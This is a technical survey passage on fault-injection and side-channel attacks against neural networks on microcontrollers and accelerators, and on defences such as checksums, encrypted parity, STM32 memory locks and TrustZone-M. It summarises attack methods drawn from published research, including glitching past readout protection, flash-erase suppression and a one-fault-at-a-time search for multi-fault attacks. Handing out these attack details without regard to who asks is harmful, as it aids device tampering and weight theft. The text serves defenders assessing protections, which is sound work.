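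The overheads are well above 0.2% because protecting the later steps takes more time than the checksum. In the convolutional layers of the keyword spotter, the checksum took 3.4% extra time, and protecting the later steps as well raised this to 13.8%.

For random errors, these results contradict the view that checking a network in software always adds too much overhead. The 0.03% rate means that a random bit flip rarely goes unnoticed. An attacker can succeed more often than that by studying a copy of the device, finding a moment when a fault goes unnoticed and striking there every time. According to Sharif and colleagues, most of the remaining errors came from unprotected code around the layers, such as the code that sets up the input, so an attacker would start there.

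Their lower-overhead variant leaves out the checks that guard individual output values, since one wrong value seldom changes a network's final answer. This cuts the overhead of the last three networks to between 6% and 13%, and random errors still cause almost no wrong classifications. But the backdoor in the experiments by Hommes and colleagues needs only one wrong value. A developer who expects an attack should therefore keep the full version, although it has not been tested against real pulses or glitches either.

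### Checking the activation function

*MAED* (Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues, 2026) checks an activation function by testing a known relation between its input and output, rather than simply repeating the calculation. For example, if y is the sigmoid of x, then y/(1 − y) = eˣ. The program calculates both sides and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a rounding error. For x = 1, the correct sigmoid is 0.731 and both sides are 2.718. An earlier laser attack made the chip skip the minus sign in the sigmoid's exponent. With that fault, y becomes 0.269 and the left side falls to 0.368, so the program raises the alarm.

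In simulations with 1,000 runs for each type of fault, the checks for sigmoid and tanh detected between 92% and 99.9% of the faults. Many of the missed faults were probably harmless, because the program calculates the exponential as a series whose later terms hardly affect the result. The simulations included skipped steps as well as flipped bits, but the faults occurred at random.

The paper reports an overhead below 1% on a microcontroller, but this figure depends on a very slow baseline. The unprotected sigmoid took 9.93 million cycles, or 0.62 seconds, on a 16 MHz ATmega328P. Batina and colleagues measured 189 microseconds for a sigmoid on the same type of chip. The check added 820 microseconds, which is 0.13% of the paper's baseline but more than four times the duration Batina and colleagues measured. In a small network on a laptop, the checks increased inference time by 56% with sigmoid,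 52% with tanh and 11% with ReLU.

Running a fast function twice would probably take fewer cycles. The constant-time functions by Tyvodar and colleagues take 108 cycles, so repeating one for each of 512 neurons adds about 55,000 cycles. In a network with 784 inputs and six cycles per MAC, that is roughly 2% of the time the MACs take.

For ReLU, Ahmadi and colleagues do use a second calculation, which doubles the function's time. The program computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) and raises an alarm if their sum is zero for a non-zero x. This detects an output stuck at zero and would also detect the skipped step in Gaine and colleagues' experiments, but it misses an output that changes from 7 to 3, because the sum is still not zero. Testing whether ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x would catch that error too, with about the same amount of computation.

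Softmax needs its own check. Hommes and colleagues describe earlier attacks, including one on a Cortex-M4, in which a clock glitch ended the softmax loop after the first category, so the network always chose that category. One proposed check tests whether the outputs add up to 1. Judging by the description of the attack, the faulty outputs would pass this check because the first would be 1 and the others 0. A second proposed check counts the loop's iterations and would catch the fault.

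None of these checks covers stored weights. Breier and colleagues describe RADAR, which stores a two-bit checksum for each group of weights. On ResNet-18, it detected 96.1% of attacks for about 1% more computation and 5.6 KB of memory. DeepDyve instead runs a second, smaller network and compares the two answers. Ahmadi and colleagues put its detection rate at 75% to 99% and its extra time at 6% to 37%. The second network must also fit in a small chip's memory.

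### Randomised checks against a deliberate attacker

An attacker who can inject the same fault twice may defeat plain duplication, because both runs can then produce the same wrong result. Erata, Chiu and colleagues address this in *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) by making each run work on different random numbers. They developed the method for cryptography, as a defence against both faults and power analysis.

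To multiply an input x by a weight w, the program draws a random number r and uses

w × x = w × (x + r) − w × r

With w = 3, x = 5 and r = 9, the result is 42 − 27 = 15. A second run with r = 4 gives the same result, 27 − 12 = 15. If an attacker forces the first product to zero in both runs, the results are −27 and −12, which differ. The split into x + r and r resembles the shares in masked software, which is why one method can help against both types of attack.

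*Fault Injection Attacks and Countermeasures on TinyML Algorithms* (Etim, Nampally and colleagues, HOST 2026) extends the method to neural networks. According to Hommes and colleagues, it covers the sigmoid, matrix multiplication and convolution.

Hommes and colleagues applied the same idea to two of the operations they had attacked. The first was the routine that copies the input picture, which a layer's checksum can't protect. Their version reads each pixel twice, disguises each reading with a different random number, compares the results and then reads back the stored pixel. Of 500 electromagnetic pulses, 21.4% triggered the alarm and none changed a pixel unnoticed. With only 500 tries, the true rate of unnoticed changes could still be as high as about 0.6%, so the device should also stop after a few alarms.

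The second was the instruction that does two multiplications at once in Arm's library. Protecting it takes ten instructions instead of one and eight registers instead of four. Hommes and colleagues expect this to slow the network down by about a factor of ten, far more than running everything twice. Protecting a whole layer at once should be faster. Each of the two runs needs two products, Wx + Wr and Wr, so the layer would take roughly four times as long, plus the time for random numbers and comparisons.

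Even this protection assumes that a fault affects only one of the two runs. In simulation, Hommes and colleagues found eight pairs of instructions in the protected multiplication that an attacker could skip to get a wrong result past the check. Their pulse generator recovered too slowly to hit both of the points they identified in the copying routine, but they note that a commercial device can fire much faster. A developer could add a third run to force the attacker to inject more faults, but that would slow the network further.

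## An accelerator chip that detects faults for 5.9% more area

Software checks slow every inference, and a well-timed fault can make the processor skip them. An accelerator can instead run its checks in a separate circuit while it computes. *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks* (Maji, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a 28-nanometre chip that does this, the first manufactured neural-network accelerator with built-in fault detection.

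The example application is a smart card that recognises its owner's thumbprint. The card reader extracts features from the print and sends them to the card, which reads the network's weights from a separate memory chip. An attacker with an electromagnetic coil can corrupt the features or weights on their way to the accelerator, or disturb the accelerator while it computes.

### Parity bits under encryption

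The lowest bit of an 8-bit weight hardly affects the network's answers, so the developer replaces it with a parity bit, which makes the number of 1s even. For example, the first seven bits of 7 (00000111) contain two 1s, so the last bit becomes 0 and the weight becomes 6. No weight changes by more than 1, and Maji and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy.

Parity alone is a weak check, because flipping two bits leaves the number of 1s even. If an attacker flips the top two bits of a weight of 6, it becomes 198 and still passes. The developer therefore also encrypts the weights with Craft, a lightweight cipher, so that an attacker can't predict how changing the stored data will alter the weights.

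The encryption works on blocks of 64 weights. The developer writes the top bits of all 64 weights in one row, the second bits in the next row and so on, then encrypts each of the eight rows. If an attacker changes an encrypted row, the chip decrypts it to 64 practically random bits, one for each weight. Each weight then has an even chance of passing the parity check, so the whole block passes with a probability of (1/2)⁶⁴, or about 5 in 10²⁰.

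An attacker who changes only one row always fails. Two different encrypted rows never decrypt to the same bits, so at least one of the 64 bits must be wrong, and the weight containing it fails the check. To avoid detection, the attacker has to change two or more rows and hope that their errors cancel in every weight.

Each block is 64 bytes, or 512 bits. The paper gives the size as "0.5kB", which should be read as half a kilobit. That reading also fits the paper's comparison with an ordinary cryptographic checksum, where adding 64 bits to each block takes 12.5% more memory. The parity bits take no extra memory, apart from some padding to fill the last block.

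Craft also uses the memory address as an input, so a valid block fails the check if an attacker moves it to another address. But an old block at its original address would still pass. This matters most for the thumbprint features, which the chip checks in the same way. An attacker who records an authorised user's encrypted features could send them again later, unless the system changes the key or the address input each time. The paper doesn't address this case.

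### The cipher as a sensor

Checking the parity of the weights can't detect errors that occur later, during the computation. To detect these, the chip keeps the Craft cipher running alongside the network as a sensor, because a broad electromagnetic pulse that disturbs the network is likely to disturb the cipher too. A small extra circuit tracks the parity of each group of four bits in the cipher and raises an error flag if a group's parity doesn't match.

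In their later review, Lee and colleagues describe the sensor as a loop in which the cipher encrypts and decrypts the same data, then compares the result with the starting value. This works well because every step of a cipher is reversible, so two different states can't become the same state and a single error remains until the comparison. But in a neural network, a ReLU can turn a wrong negative sum into the correct output of zero.

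When the chip detects an error, it can request the data again or repeat the computation. If errors continue, it alerts the user.

### Tests and overhead

Maji and colleagues first switched the protections off and searched for the position where pulses from a 4 mm probe disturbed the chip most. They then switched the protections on and attacked the weights and biases, the inputs, and the computation 100,000 times each. The chip detected every fault, so the true miss rate for such pulses is probably below 0.003%.

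The journal version, *An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks* (2024), also covers clock glitches. Lee and colleagues report that the chip detected all three million glitches. Such glitches are a realistic threat to accelerators because a single one can cause a chosen misclassification, as Malik, Aydin and Aysu describe in *Precision Strike* (2025).

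The protection adds 5.9% to the accelerator's area. If the accelerator takes up 5% of a microcontroller's die, the die grows by 0.3%. Energy per MAC rises by 37%, from 1.37 to 1.88 picojoules, probably because the cipher runs all the time. If all the energy the machine monitor uses while awake rose by 37%, its eight-year battery would last about six years, compared with 20 months with masking.

### Why one cipher is smaller than a second datapath

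Maji and colleagues compare their chip with earlier fault-resistant chips for AES encryption.

| Chip | Detection method | Faults covered | Extra area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural-network accelerator, 28 nm | cipher as sensor, encrypted parity | electromagnetic | 5.9% |
| AES, 180 nm | sensors for the current a laser causes in the silicon | laser | 28% |
| AES, Intel 4 process | arithmetic and parity checks | any | 40% |
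| AES, 130 nm | duplicated datapath | any | 104% |

Duplication requires a second copy of every circuit it protects, plus a comparison of the two outputs. In the neural-network accelerator, one cipher circuit monitors all 16 processing elements, and it would be the same size if there were 32. The chip already needs the cipher to decrypt the weights, so using it as a sensor adds little circuitry.

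The difference is smaller in absolute area than in percentage terms, however, because an AES engine is a small circuit. If the accelerator's area is about 0.1 mm², like that of the unprotected version of the masked 28-nanometre chip, 5.9% is about 0.006 mm². Duplicating an AES engine of that size would add the same area but count as 100% overhead.

The cipher detects only disturbances that reach it, whereas a duplicated datapath compares two results and can catch an error in either copy, whatever the cause.

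### Faults the sensor could miss

A narrow laser pulse could therefore corrupt a processing element without affecting the cipher. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the chip can't detect faults this precise. The tests with the 4 mm probe don't cover such faults, because a square accelerator of 0.1 mm² would be about 0.3 mm wide and the probe would span both the network and the cipher.

The test position also favoured the defence. Maji and colleagues chose it because the unprotected chip was most vulnerable there. An attacker who knows about the sensor would instead look for a place where a fault disrupts the network but not the cipher. *EMMap* (2025) describes a systematic search for such places on microcontrollers, which starts with a coarse grid of probe positions and then scans the promising areas more finely. Even voltage glitches may not affect a whole chip equally, and Dana, Monfared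 and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchSnipe*, are working towards voltage faults that hit only part of a chip.

A clock glitch reaches the whole accelerator but may not cause errors in every part of it. If a multiplication took 4 nanoseconds and a step of the cipher took 3, a glitch that shortened one clock cycle to 3.5 nanoseconds would corrupt the multiplication but not the cipher. The three million detected glitches suggest that this isn't a problem on the tested chip, but anyone copying the design would have to make sure that any glitch that corrupts the network also corrupts the cipher.

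Designers could also spread several small sensors over the accelerator. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (2025) presents one that measures the width of clock pulses and detects all twelve possible types of clock glitch. It occupies 0.0015 mm² in an older 65-nanometre process, so four of them would add about 6% to a 0.1 mm² accelerator. These sensors might still miss a laser pulse that flips a stored bit without disturbing the clock. A layer checksum like the one in software would catch many such errors because it checks the arithmetic, and an accelerator could compute it as one extra neuron per layer.

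### When the alarm fails

An attacker who can hit the error flag with a second, precise pulse could clear it before the chip responds, and the paper describes no protection for the flag. A safer circuit would withhold the answer until it received a code of several bits confirming that all checks had passed. A single flipped bit would then block the answer instead of releasing it.

A chip can also detect a fault correctly but fail to respond to it. The *Chypnosis* attack (2026) lowers a chip's supply voltage until its clock stops, while the chip retains its data. Some chips are designed to clear their secrets when the clock behaves abnormally, but the attack prevents this. It is meant to read secrets rather than change answers, but any alarm response that needs a running clock could have the same weakness.

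Even a working alarm can leak information. Suppose an attacker forces one bit inside the cipher to 0. If the bit was 1, the alarm goes off, and if it was already 0, nothing happens. In a statistical ineffective fault attack, the attacker collects the cases without an alarm and can use them to work out the key. *Impeccable Circuits II* (2020), which uses Craft as its test case, reports that circuits with error detection alone are "trivially vulnerable" to this attack, while circuits that correct errors resist it. On the accelerator, the alarm would be easy to observe if it made the chip request its data again. The attack would need more precise faults than those in the tests.

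### No protection against power analysis

The accelerator decrypts the weights before using them and doesn't split them into shares, so its power consumption depends on the weights, as it does on any unprotected chip. The paper describes no masking for Craft either, so an attacker might recover the cipher's key by power analysis. With the key, they could defeat the first fault protection too, by encrypting their own weights with correct parity bits, which the chip would accept.

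Maji's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Energy-Efficient Security Solutions for Next-Generation Embedded Systems*, presents the masked accelerator and the fault-detecting one as separate developments. Merging them would take some redesign. The masked chip allows only weights that are powers of two. If it stored each weight as a number of places to shift, changing the lowest bit would double or halve the weight, leaving no unimportant bit to replace with parity.

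Newer work still tends to treat the two threats separately. *No TPU Left Behind* protects Google's Edge TPU against power analysis by training several versions of each layer and choosing among them at random, but it leaves fault attacks to other defences. With this protection, a developer couldn't detect faults by running the same input twice and checking that the outputs are identical, because the two runs would normally use different weights.

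### Designs that combine both protections

The recent designs that combine side-channel and fault protection and report detailed overheads are for ciphers. Kandi, Baksi and colleagues (*Side-Channel and Fault Resistant ASCON Implementation*, 2024) protected the lightweight cipher Ascon with a three-share threshold implementation and a majority vote among three copies of the circuit. They calculated the area for a 130-nanometre process but didn't test the design against side-channel attacks.

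| Protection | Area | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Three shares | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Three copies | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Both | 11.3 | 21.5 |

The paper reports 4.5, 2.83 and 12.57 times the area, but these are ratios of cell counts, so the table uses the paper's measurements in square micrometres. The overheads roughly multiply because each of the three copies has to be masked. On an FPGA, the version with three copies was hardly larger than the unprotected one. Kandi and colleagues suspect that the design software removed the extra copies as unnecessary, much as a compiler can undo constant-time code.

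Gewehr, Aksoy and colleagues (2026), in *Kalyna Block Cipher*, combined masking, hiding and duplication for a Ukrainian encryption standard. Their estimates before manufacture, relative to the unprotected cipher, reach these values:

| Protection | Area | Time | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masking and hiding | 1.9 | 1.5 | 15.5 |
| The same with a second copy | 2.5 | 1.5 | 18.4 |
| The same with every operation run twice | 2.2 | 3.7 | 46.4 |

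In simulations, the second copy increased leakage because both copies process the same data at the same time and their signals add up. Running each operation twice avoided this but took more time and energy.

The researchers also had a 65-nanometre chip made with the last version in the table. That version used 11.57 nanojoules to encrypt a block, 41% more than the 8.18 nanojoules used by an unprotected version on the same chip. Such a small increase is hard to reconcile with the estimates. The protected version took twice as many cycles, so it would have used less energy per cycle than the unprotected one despite having 3.3 times the cell area. The chip shows that the design works, but its energy overhead remains uncertain.

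The combined protection can also be built into a processor. In *Extending and Accelerating Inner Product Masking with Fault Detection*, Cui, Luo and colleagues (2025) build on a form of masking that can also detect faults. Because this masking is slow in software on embedded devices, they propose a dedicated unit that software controls through new instructions, similar to the RISC-V coprocessor for masked inference.

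Combining masking with the cipher-based sensor should add less area to a neural-network accelerator than combining it with a second datapath. Masking added 64% to the area of the earlier 28-nanometre chip. If masking also enlarged the fault-detection circuit 4.1-fold, as it did Ascon, that circuit's overhead would rise from 5.9% to about 24%, for a total increase of 88%. Duplicating the masked accelerator would add about 228%. On a die where the accelerator takes up 5% of the area, the sensor-based design would add 4.4% to the die and duplication would add 11.4%. The sensor-based design would still miss narrow faults and have the high energy overhead of masking.

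## Memory locks, error correction and voltage detection on STM32 microcontrollers

Ordinary microcontrollers come with protections that a developer only has to switch on, unlike masking, shuffling and checksums, which require new code or new hardware. The 2024 survey assessed these built-in protections from the documentation for the STM32 family, a widely used range of Arm Cortex-M chips made by STMicroelectronics. STMicroelectronics has since updated that documentation, and researchers have attacked the memory locks on real chips.

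### What each feature was built to stop

The table covers six features described in STMicroelectronics' *Introduction to security for STM32 MCUs* (2026). Not every chip in the family has all six.

| Feature | Built to stop | Effect on stored weights | Effect on inference and its result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readout protection | copying firmware through the debug port | keeps out an ordinary debugger | fully hides SRAM only at the highest level |
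| Execute-only regions | one company copying another's code | none, because weights are data | hides the inference code |
| Write protection | erasing or overwriting flash | stops a program from replacing the network | none |
| Secure boot | running altered firmware | detects changes at start-up | none after start-up |
| Error-correcting memory | random bit errors | repairs one wrong bit per word | covers SRAM only on some chips |
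| Voltage detector | running on too little voltage | none | can prompt the program to discard a result |

Readout protection has three levels on most chips. At level 0, anyone can read the flash through the debug port. At level 1, a debugger can't read or change the flash, but the owner can return the chip to level 0, which erases the flash first. Level 2 disables the debug port, permanently on most families.

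The processor can run code in an execute-only region, but neither a program nor a debugger can read it. Weights stored as data can't go there because the program has to read them. A developer could instead write each weight into an instruction, but on a Cortex-M0+ each multiply-accumulate would then need about four two-byte instructions, or 8 bytes for each 8-bit weight. The network that Gaine and colleagues attacked would grow from 71 KB to about 567 KB, more than twice the flash of the largest STM32C0 chips.

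Secure boot is a program that runs first after every reset and checks that the firmware is genuine. If the weights are part of the firmware, the chip won't start if someone has altered the network. Secure boot doesn't stop a backdoor like the one Hommes and colleagues planted, because the attacker tampers with the network before the developer approves it. STMicroelectronics doesn't offer its standard secure-boot package for the older STM32F0, F1, F2 and F3 families, although Huckelberry and colleagues describe secure boot as readily available.

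### Error correction and the voltage detector

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each word. STMicroelectronics' *STM32G0 Memory Flash FLASH* describes eight check bits for every 64-bit word of flash on the STM32G0, enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two. A single flipped bit in a word holding eight 8-bit weights therefore does no harm.

The manufacturer considers error correction mainly a safety feature that also gives some protection against fault injection. A strong electromagnetic pulse can easily cause more errors than the code can repair. Breier and colleagues' pulses changed roughly 7% of bits. At that rate, a word with its check bits would have five wrong bits on average, and only about one word in nine would have two or fewer. The chip couldn't repair this damage, but it would probably detect it, because some of the many damaged words would fail the check.

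Error correction also covers only stored values, so it can't detect a skipped instruction or a wrong multiplication result. Inputs and intermediate results are in SRAM, where many chips have only one parity bit per byte, which misses two flipped bits in the same byte. STMicroelectronics lists the STM32F1 and L1 as lacking error correction, although Huckelberry and colleagues write that all STM32 chips have it. *Embedded flash memory (FLASH)*, a chapter of the STM32C0 manual, also specifies flash without error correction.

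The voltage detector interrupts the program when the supply falls below a chosen threshold. The program can then clear secrets from SRAM or discard the current result, but the developer has to write that response. A glitch may be over before the program reacts. The program also has to switch the detector on after every reset, so the detector offers no protection before then.

None of the six features reduces power leakage during inference. According to STMicroelectronics, its general-purpose chips usually have "no efficient hardware countermeasure" against side-channel attacks. The exceptions are cryptographic circuits, such as the hardened AES engine in the STM32U5 and H5, but these circuits can't run a neural network.

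### Checking the gaps on small chips

Huckelberry and colleagues list three gaps in the memory locks on Cortex-M0+ chips: SRAM is readable, execute-only code is limited to 512 bytes, and write protection covers at most 4 KB of flash and no SRAM.

Level 1 readout protection doesn't cover the SRAM on the STM32G0, a Cortex-M0+ family. *Embedded flash memory (FLASH)*, a chapter of its manual, lists only the flash, the chip's settings and a few backup registers as protected. An attacker who can read a neuron's sum from SRAM doesn't need power traces to find its weights. If the sum is 108 when all inputs are 0 and 105 when one input changes to 1, the weight for that input is −3.

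Level 2 closes this gap by disabling the debug port. Larger chips also have the gap at level 1. On the STM32F4, a Cortex-M4 family, protection extends only to a small backup SRAM. On the STM32WB, it includes one block of the main SRAM, according to STMicroelectronics' *STM32WB Security Memories Protections*.

The 512-byte and 4 KB limits appear to be a misreading of the manufacturer's current documents, where these figures are the steps in which a developer can set the protection, not the maximum amount of protected memory. On the STM32G0, the developer chooses the start and end of up to two execute-only areas per flash bank in steps of 512 bytes, and the areas can cover the entire flash. Write protection works in steps of 2 KB on the STM32G0 and in 4 KB sectors on the STM32L0.

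The survey is right that these small chips can't write-protect their SRAM, but this hardly matters for inference, which has to write intermediate results there constantly.

### Reading firmware from a locked chip

*SECGlitcher (Part 1)*, written by Hechenberger and Robertz for the security company SEC Consult, describes a voltage-glitching attack on an STM32F429, a Cortex-M4 chip. With readout protection set to level 1, the attack read about 155 KB of protected firmware overnight. At that rate, an attacker could copy the 71 KB of weights from Gaine and colleagues' network in half a night and the keyword spotter's 687 KB in four or five nights.

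Hechenberger and Robertz conclude that STM32 chips "must be seen as insecure" even with readout protection on. That is a broad conclusion from tests of only a few chips on development boards. On one board, they removed most of the capacitors that steady the power supply, and an attacker might have to modify a finished product in the same way. However, other researchers have also broken this protection. The best-known case is probably from 2022, when Joe Grand recovered $2 million in cryptocurrency with a related attack on an STM32 device.

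Level 2 is stronger, but attackers have bypassed it too. *Unlock the Door to my Secrets, but don't Forget to Glitch* (Schink, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier glitching attacks that reopened the disabled debug port on several STM32 chips. An attacker could retry these attacks almost without limit and with little risk of damaging the chip.

### Unlocking a chip without erasing it

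Schink and colleagues studied another weakness, in how a chip returns from level 1 to level 0. The chip is supposed to erase its flash before it unlocks. In a flash-erase-suppression attack, a fault makes the erasure fail, but the chip still unlocks, so the attacker can read everything.

The tests covered seven types of chip from four manufacturers. The table shows how often the flash survived. The figures for electromagnetic pulses combine results from at least four chips of each type, at the best probe positions.

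| Chip | Manufacturer | Voltage glitches | Electromagnetic pulses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STM32L422 | STMicroelectronics | 100% | 70–100% |
| STM32L151 | STMicroelectronics | no success | 70–80% |
| STM32L162 | STMicroelectronics | no success | up to 60% |
| APM32F103 | Geehy | no success | 70–100% |
| GD32E103 | GigaDevice | no success | 70–100% |
| AT32F415 | Artery | 3.7% | 20–70% |
| AT32F421 | Artery | no success | 90–100% |

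The equipment cost at most $6,500, about a fifth of the price of the electromagnetic bench that Gaine and colleagues used. On the STM32L422, the attack also exposed code in execute-only regions.

A failed attempt usually erases the flash or damages the chip. This is a serious obstacle if the attacker wants a cryptographic key that exists on only one device. But a manufacturer normally puts the same network in every unit of a product, so an attacker who wants the weights can buy more units. Even with a success rate of 20%, they would need only five on average. They would also need some chips for practice, since the researchers destroyed several while looking for settings that worked.

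Software can hardly fix this weakness because the chip's hardware does the erasing and unlocking. Schink and colleagues suggest that future chips check that the flash is empty before they unlock. On existing chips, a developer could encrypt secrets with a key that the user enters each time. This works for a cryptocurrency wallet but not for a sensor that has to restart by itself.

Level 2 is the more practical protection for most products because it blocks the unlocking command. This makes the attack harder, since an attacker would first have to reopen the debug port. However, STMicroelectronics can't examine a faulty chip set to level 2. The Geehy and GigaDevice chips in the study have no equivalent setting.

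### What newer STM32 families add

Newer STM32 chips give the owner more control over unlocking. On the STM32U0, U5 and C5, a developer can set a password for returning to a lower protection level. The STM32H5 replaces the old levels with a longer series of product states and uses certificates to decide who may debug the chip. STMicroelectronics' *Introduction to STM32H5 security* presents the product states and certificate-based debugging as the family's most notable security changes.

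Either method should make erase suppression harder, because an attacker without the password or certificate would have to defeat the check with another fault before unlocking could start. Schink and colleagues tested none of these families, so it's unclear how much protection either method adds in practice. Some newer chips also have TrustZone, which separates trusted software from the rest of the program.

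If a network is too large for the chip's own flash, a developer can store the weights in a separate memory chip. An attacker can read that chip directly, so the weights need encryption. The STM32L5, U5, H5 and some H7 chips can decrypt this memory as they read it. This delays each access by less than 12 bus cycles and takes no SRAM, whereas decrypting everything in advance would require room for the whole network. The H7R and H7S have a newer engine that also resists power analysis, with a delay of 11 to 36 cycles. With either engine, the processor still receives decrypted weights, and its computation leaks as it would without encryption.

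The STM32N6 has a neural-network accelerator but no internal flash, so the weights have to come from external memory. Permanent fuses control how the chip starts and who can debug it, and filters restrict which parts of the chip can access which memory. STMicroelectronics describes these protections in its security guide but does not describe any side-channel or fault protection for the accelerator.

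### Why memory protection comes first

Masking the computation does little to keep the weights secret if an attacker can copy them from flash. The masked software by Athanasiou and colleagues stores both shares of each weight on the same chip, so an attacker who copies both can recover the weight by adding them.

Copying the flash is also more efficient than power analysis. Even under favourable conditions, Fillo and colleagues needed 171 traces to recover a single weight. A complete copy of the flash contains every weight exactly, and the program that uses them. The attacker can then load the program onto another chip and practise fault attacks against its checks.

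A developer who wants to protect the weights should therefore start with the strongest lock the product allows, usually level 2 or its equivalent. The lock adds no time to inference and uses no SRAM. Once power analysis takes an attacker more effort than copying the flash, further masking adds little protection for the weights. Encrypting them helps only if the key is harder to copy than the flash. For products that need the highest protection, STMicroelectronics recommends adding a secure element, a separate chip built to resist physical attacks. That chip could protect the key, but the microcontroller would still need the decrypted weights for inference.

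If the user's data is the main secret, the device would need masking or hiding, because locking the flash doesn't protect that data from power analysis. In the fitness-tracker example from Maji and colleagues, an attacker would want the heart signals that pass through the network even if the network itself were public.

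## Glitch-protected microcontrollers under repeated faults

A single well-timed fault unlocked several of the chips in the previous section. Some newer microcontrollers have protections meant to withstand one fault, such as settings the hardware checks twice and detectors that halt the chip when they sense a glitch. Researchers have tested these protections by injecting several faults in a row, and one manufacturer offered a public reward for breaking its chip.

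### TrustZone-M and the chips that have it

TrustZone-M divides the software on a Cortex-M processor into a trusted part, which can use all memory, and an untrusted part, which can use only the memory assigned to it. A developer could put a network's weights and inference code in the trusted part and the wireless software in the untrusted part. The wireless software could then request a classification through a fixed entry point but couldn't read the weights, even if a remote attacker took control of it.

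The hardware checks each memory access twice. The processor first looks up the address in two maps, one built in by the manufacturer and one that the trusted software sets at start-up, and applies the stricter result. A separate circuit between the processor and the memory then checks the access again.

Newer processors such as the Cortex-M23 and M33 offer TrustZone and are no longer expensive. The RP2350, which has two Cortex-M33 cores, costs between $0.80 and $1.20, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. Its 150 MHz clock rate is within the range of the example boards in a survey by Huckelberry and colleagues, who write that small machine-learning microcontrollers lack TrustZone. That is true of chips with older processors such as the Cortex-M0+, M3 and M4, the targets of most attacks described so far. The older processors remain common, so a developer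 has to check each chip for TrustZone.

TrustZone mainly protects against remote attackers. Yiu (2023) explains in Arm's developer guidance, *What can software developers do about side-channel and fault injection attacks?*, that TrustZone "is not designed to handle physical attacks". It doesn't reduce power leakage, so an attacker can still recover weights from power traces of trusted code.

### Four faults in one start-up

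TrustZone's two checks depend on settings that the trusted software writes each time the chip starts. If a fault makes the processor skip one of those writes, the corresponding check stays off. The other check normally still blocks the attacker, because the two no longer mark the same memory as protected.

NXP adds a further safeguard to some of its chips. The program writes an important setting to two separate registers, and the hardware raises an alarm if they differ. This detects an attack that skips one write but not one that skips both, because the registers still match.

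*Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* (Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi, 2023) describes attacks on four chips with TrustZone-M, using a device that injects several voltage glitches during one start-up. The attack on the two NXP chips needed four faults. The first three disabled the processor's map, the second check and its duplicate setting. The fourth kept the processor in its trusted state when it started the untrusted program, which could then read all of the memory. The other two chips have no duplicate setting, so three faults were enough.

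| Chip | Manufacturer | Faults needed | Time to find working settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LPC55S69 | NXP | 4 | 8 hours |
| RT600 | NXP | 4 | 8 hours |
| SAML11 | Atmel | 3 | 4 hours |
| STM32L5 | STMicroelectronics | 3 | 47 hours |

Attacking the STM32L5 took almost six times as long as attacking the NXP chips, even though it required one fewer fault, so the number of faults is only a rough guide to how much effort an attack takes.

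With the best settings, the first fault in the attack on an NXP chip succeeded in 45% of attempts, the first two together in 2.5%, the first three in 0.23%, and all four, which the complete attack needs, in about three attempts per million. (The paper's tables give a tenth of that last rate, which doesn't fit its other figures.) A million attempts took only a day and a half, so the complete attack succeeded about once every half day. Including the eight-hour search, it took less than a day, and most of the work was automatic.

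### How the search stayed manageable

Defences against single faults rely partly on the difficulty of timing several faults correctly. If the start-up program has 1,000 moments at which a fault could occur and the attacker has to hit four of them, there are about 41 billion combinations. Trying each one once would take roughly 170 years at the speed of these experiments, about eight attempts per second.

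Saß and colleagues avoided this by searching with one fault at a time. They used a copy of the device running a program that reports which protection a fault has disabled. In the example, a single pass over the 1,000 moments takes about two minutes. Even a well-timed fault often fails, so a real search needs many passes, but each added fault no longer multiplies the work. They then combined the faults and made small adjustments, because each fault can affect the timing of the next.

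In a test with two faults, this took 11 to 28 minutes, compared with 8 to 21 hours for trying all combinations. With four faults, it took 3.5 to 14 hours, while the full search did not finish within 24 hours in three of four runs.

The method requires the attacker to know roughly what the start-up program does. This isn't hard to learn, because manufacturers publish example code for setting up TrustZone and encourage customers to use it.

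### Random delays as a remedy

Saß and colleagues recommend a short random delay before each protected write, so that the right moment to inject a fault changes on every start. A compiler could insert the delays only where the developer asks for them, which would keep the overhead small. The delays can also be added to chips already in use, if the manufacturer or developer can update the start-up code.

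With a random delay of zero to nine clock cycles, an attacker has a one in ten chance of timing a fault correctly. This makes two faults 100 times less likely to succeed together, and four faults 10,000 times less likely. On the NXP chips, the average time to a successful attack would rise from half a day to about 14 years. This estimate assumes that the attacker can't observe the delays, and the researchers didn't test the delays against their own device.

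The glitches can also go undetected by the voltage detectors on ordinary microcontrollers. Many of these detectors measure the supply voltage only at intervals to save power. One detected a long glitch but missed two shorter ones that had a similar effect on the program.

### The RP2350 hacking challenge

Raspberry Pi's RP2350 has several protections besides TrustZone. Glitch detectors halt the chip when they sense a disturbance, and a small coprocessor adds random delays and checks that the program runs its steps in the right order. Secure boot accepts only signed firmware. The chip's permanent settings and keys are in one-time-programmable memory, where each bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. CCC's *Of Boot Vectors and Double Glitches*, the description of a talk at a hacker conference, describes the RP2350 as one of the first generally available microcontrollers with active defences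 against faults.

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret from the one-time memory of a locked chip. Nobody succeeded within the first month, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. The company's *Security through transparency* reports four successful entries and a fifth attack by Hextree, a security firm it had hired to test the chip. All five attacks require physical access to the chip.

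| Attack | What failed | Revised chip (A4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropping the one-time memory's supply during start-up | permanent lock on debugging | fixed |
| Voltage glitch in the USB start-up program | secure boot | fixed |
| Laser pulse before the signature check | secure boot | fixed |
| Two electromagnetic faults | lock on the one-time memory | fixed |
| Reading memory cells with an ion beam | secrecy of the one-time memory | not fixed |

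The ion-beam attack is slow and expensive, according to Raspberry Pi. For each pair of neighbouring bits, it reveals only whether at least one is 1. A developer can therefore store each secret bit as 01 or 10, which produce the same reading under this attack.

### Why the glitch detectors missed the faults

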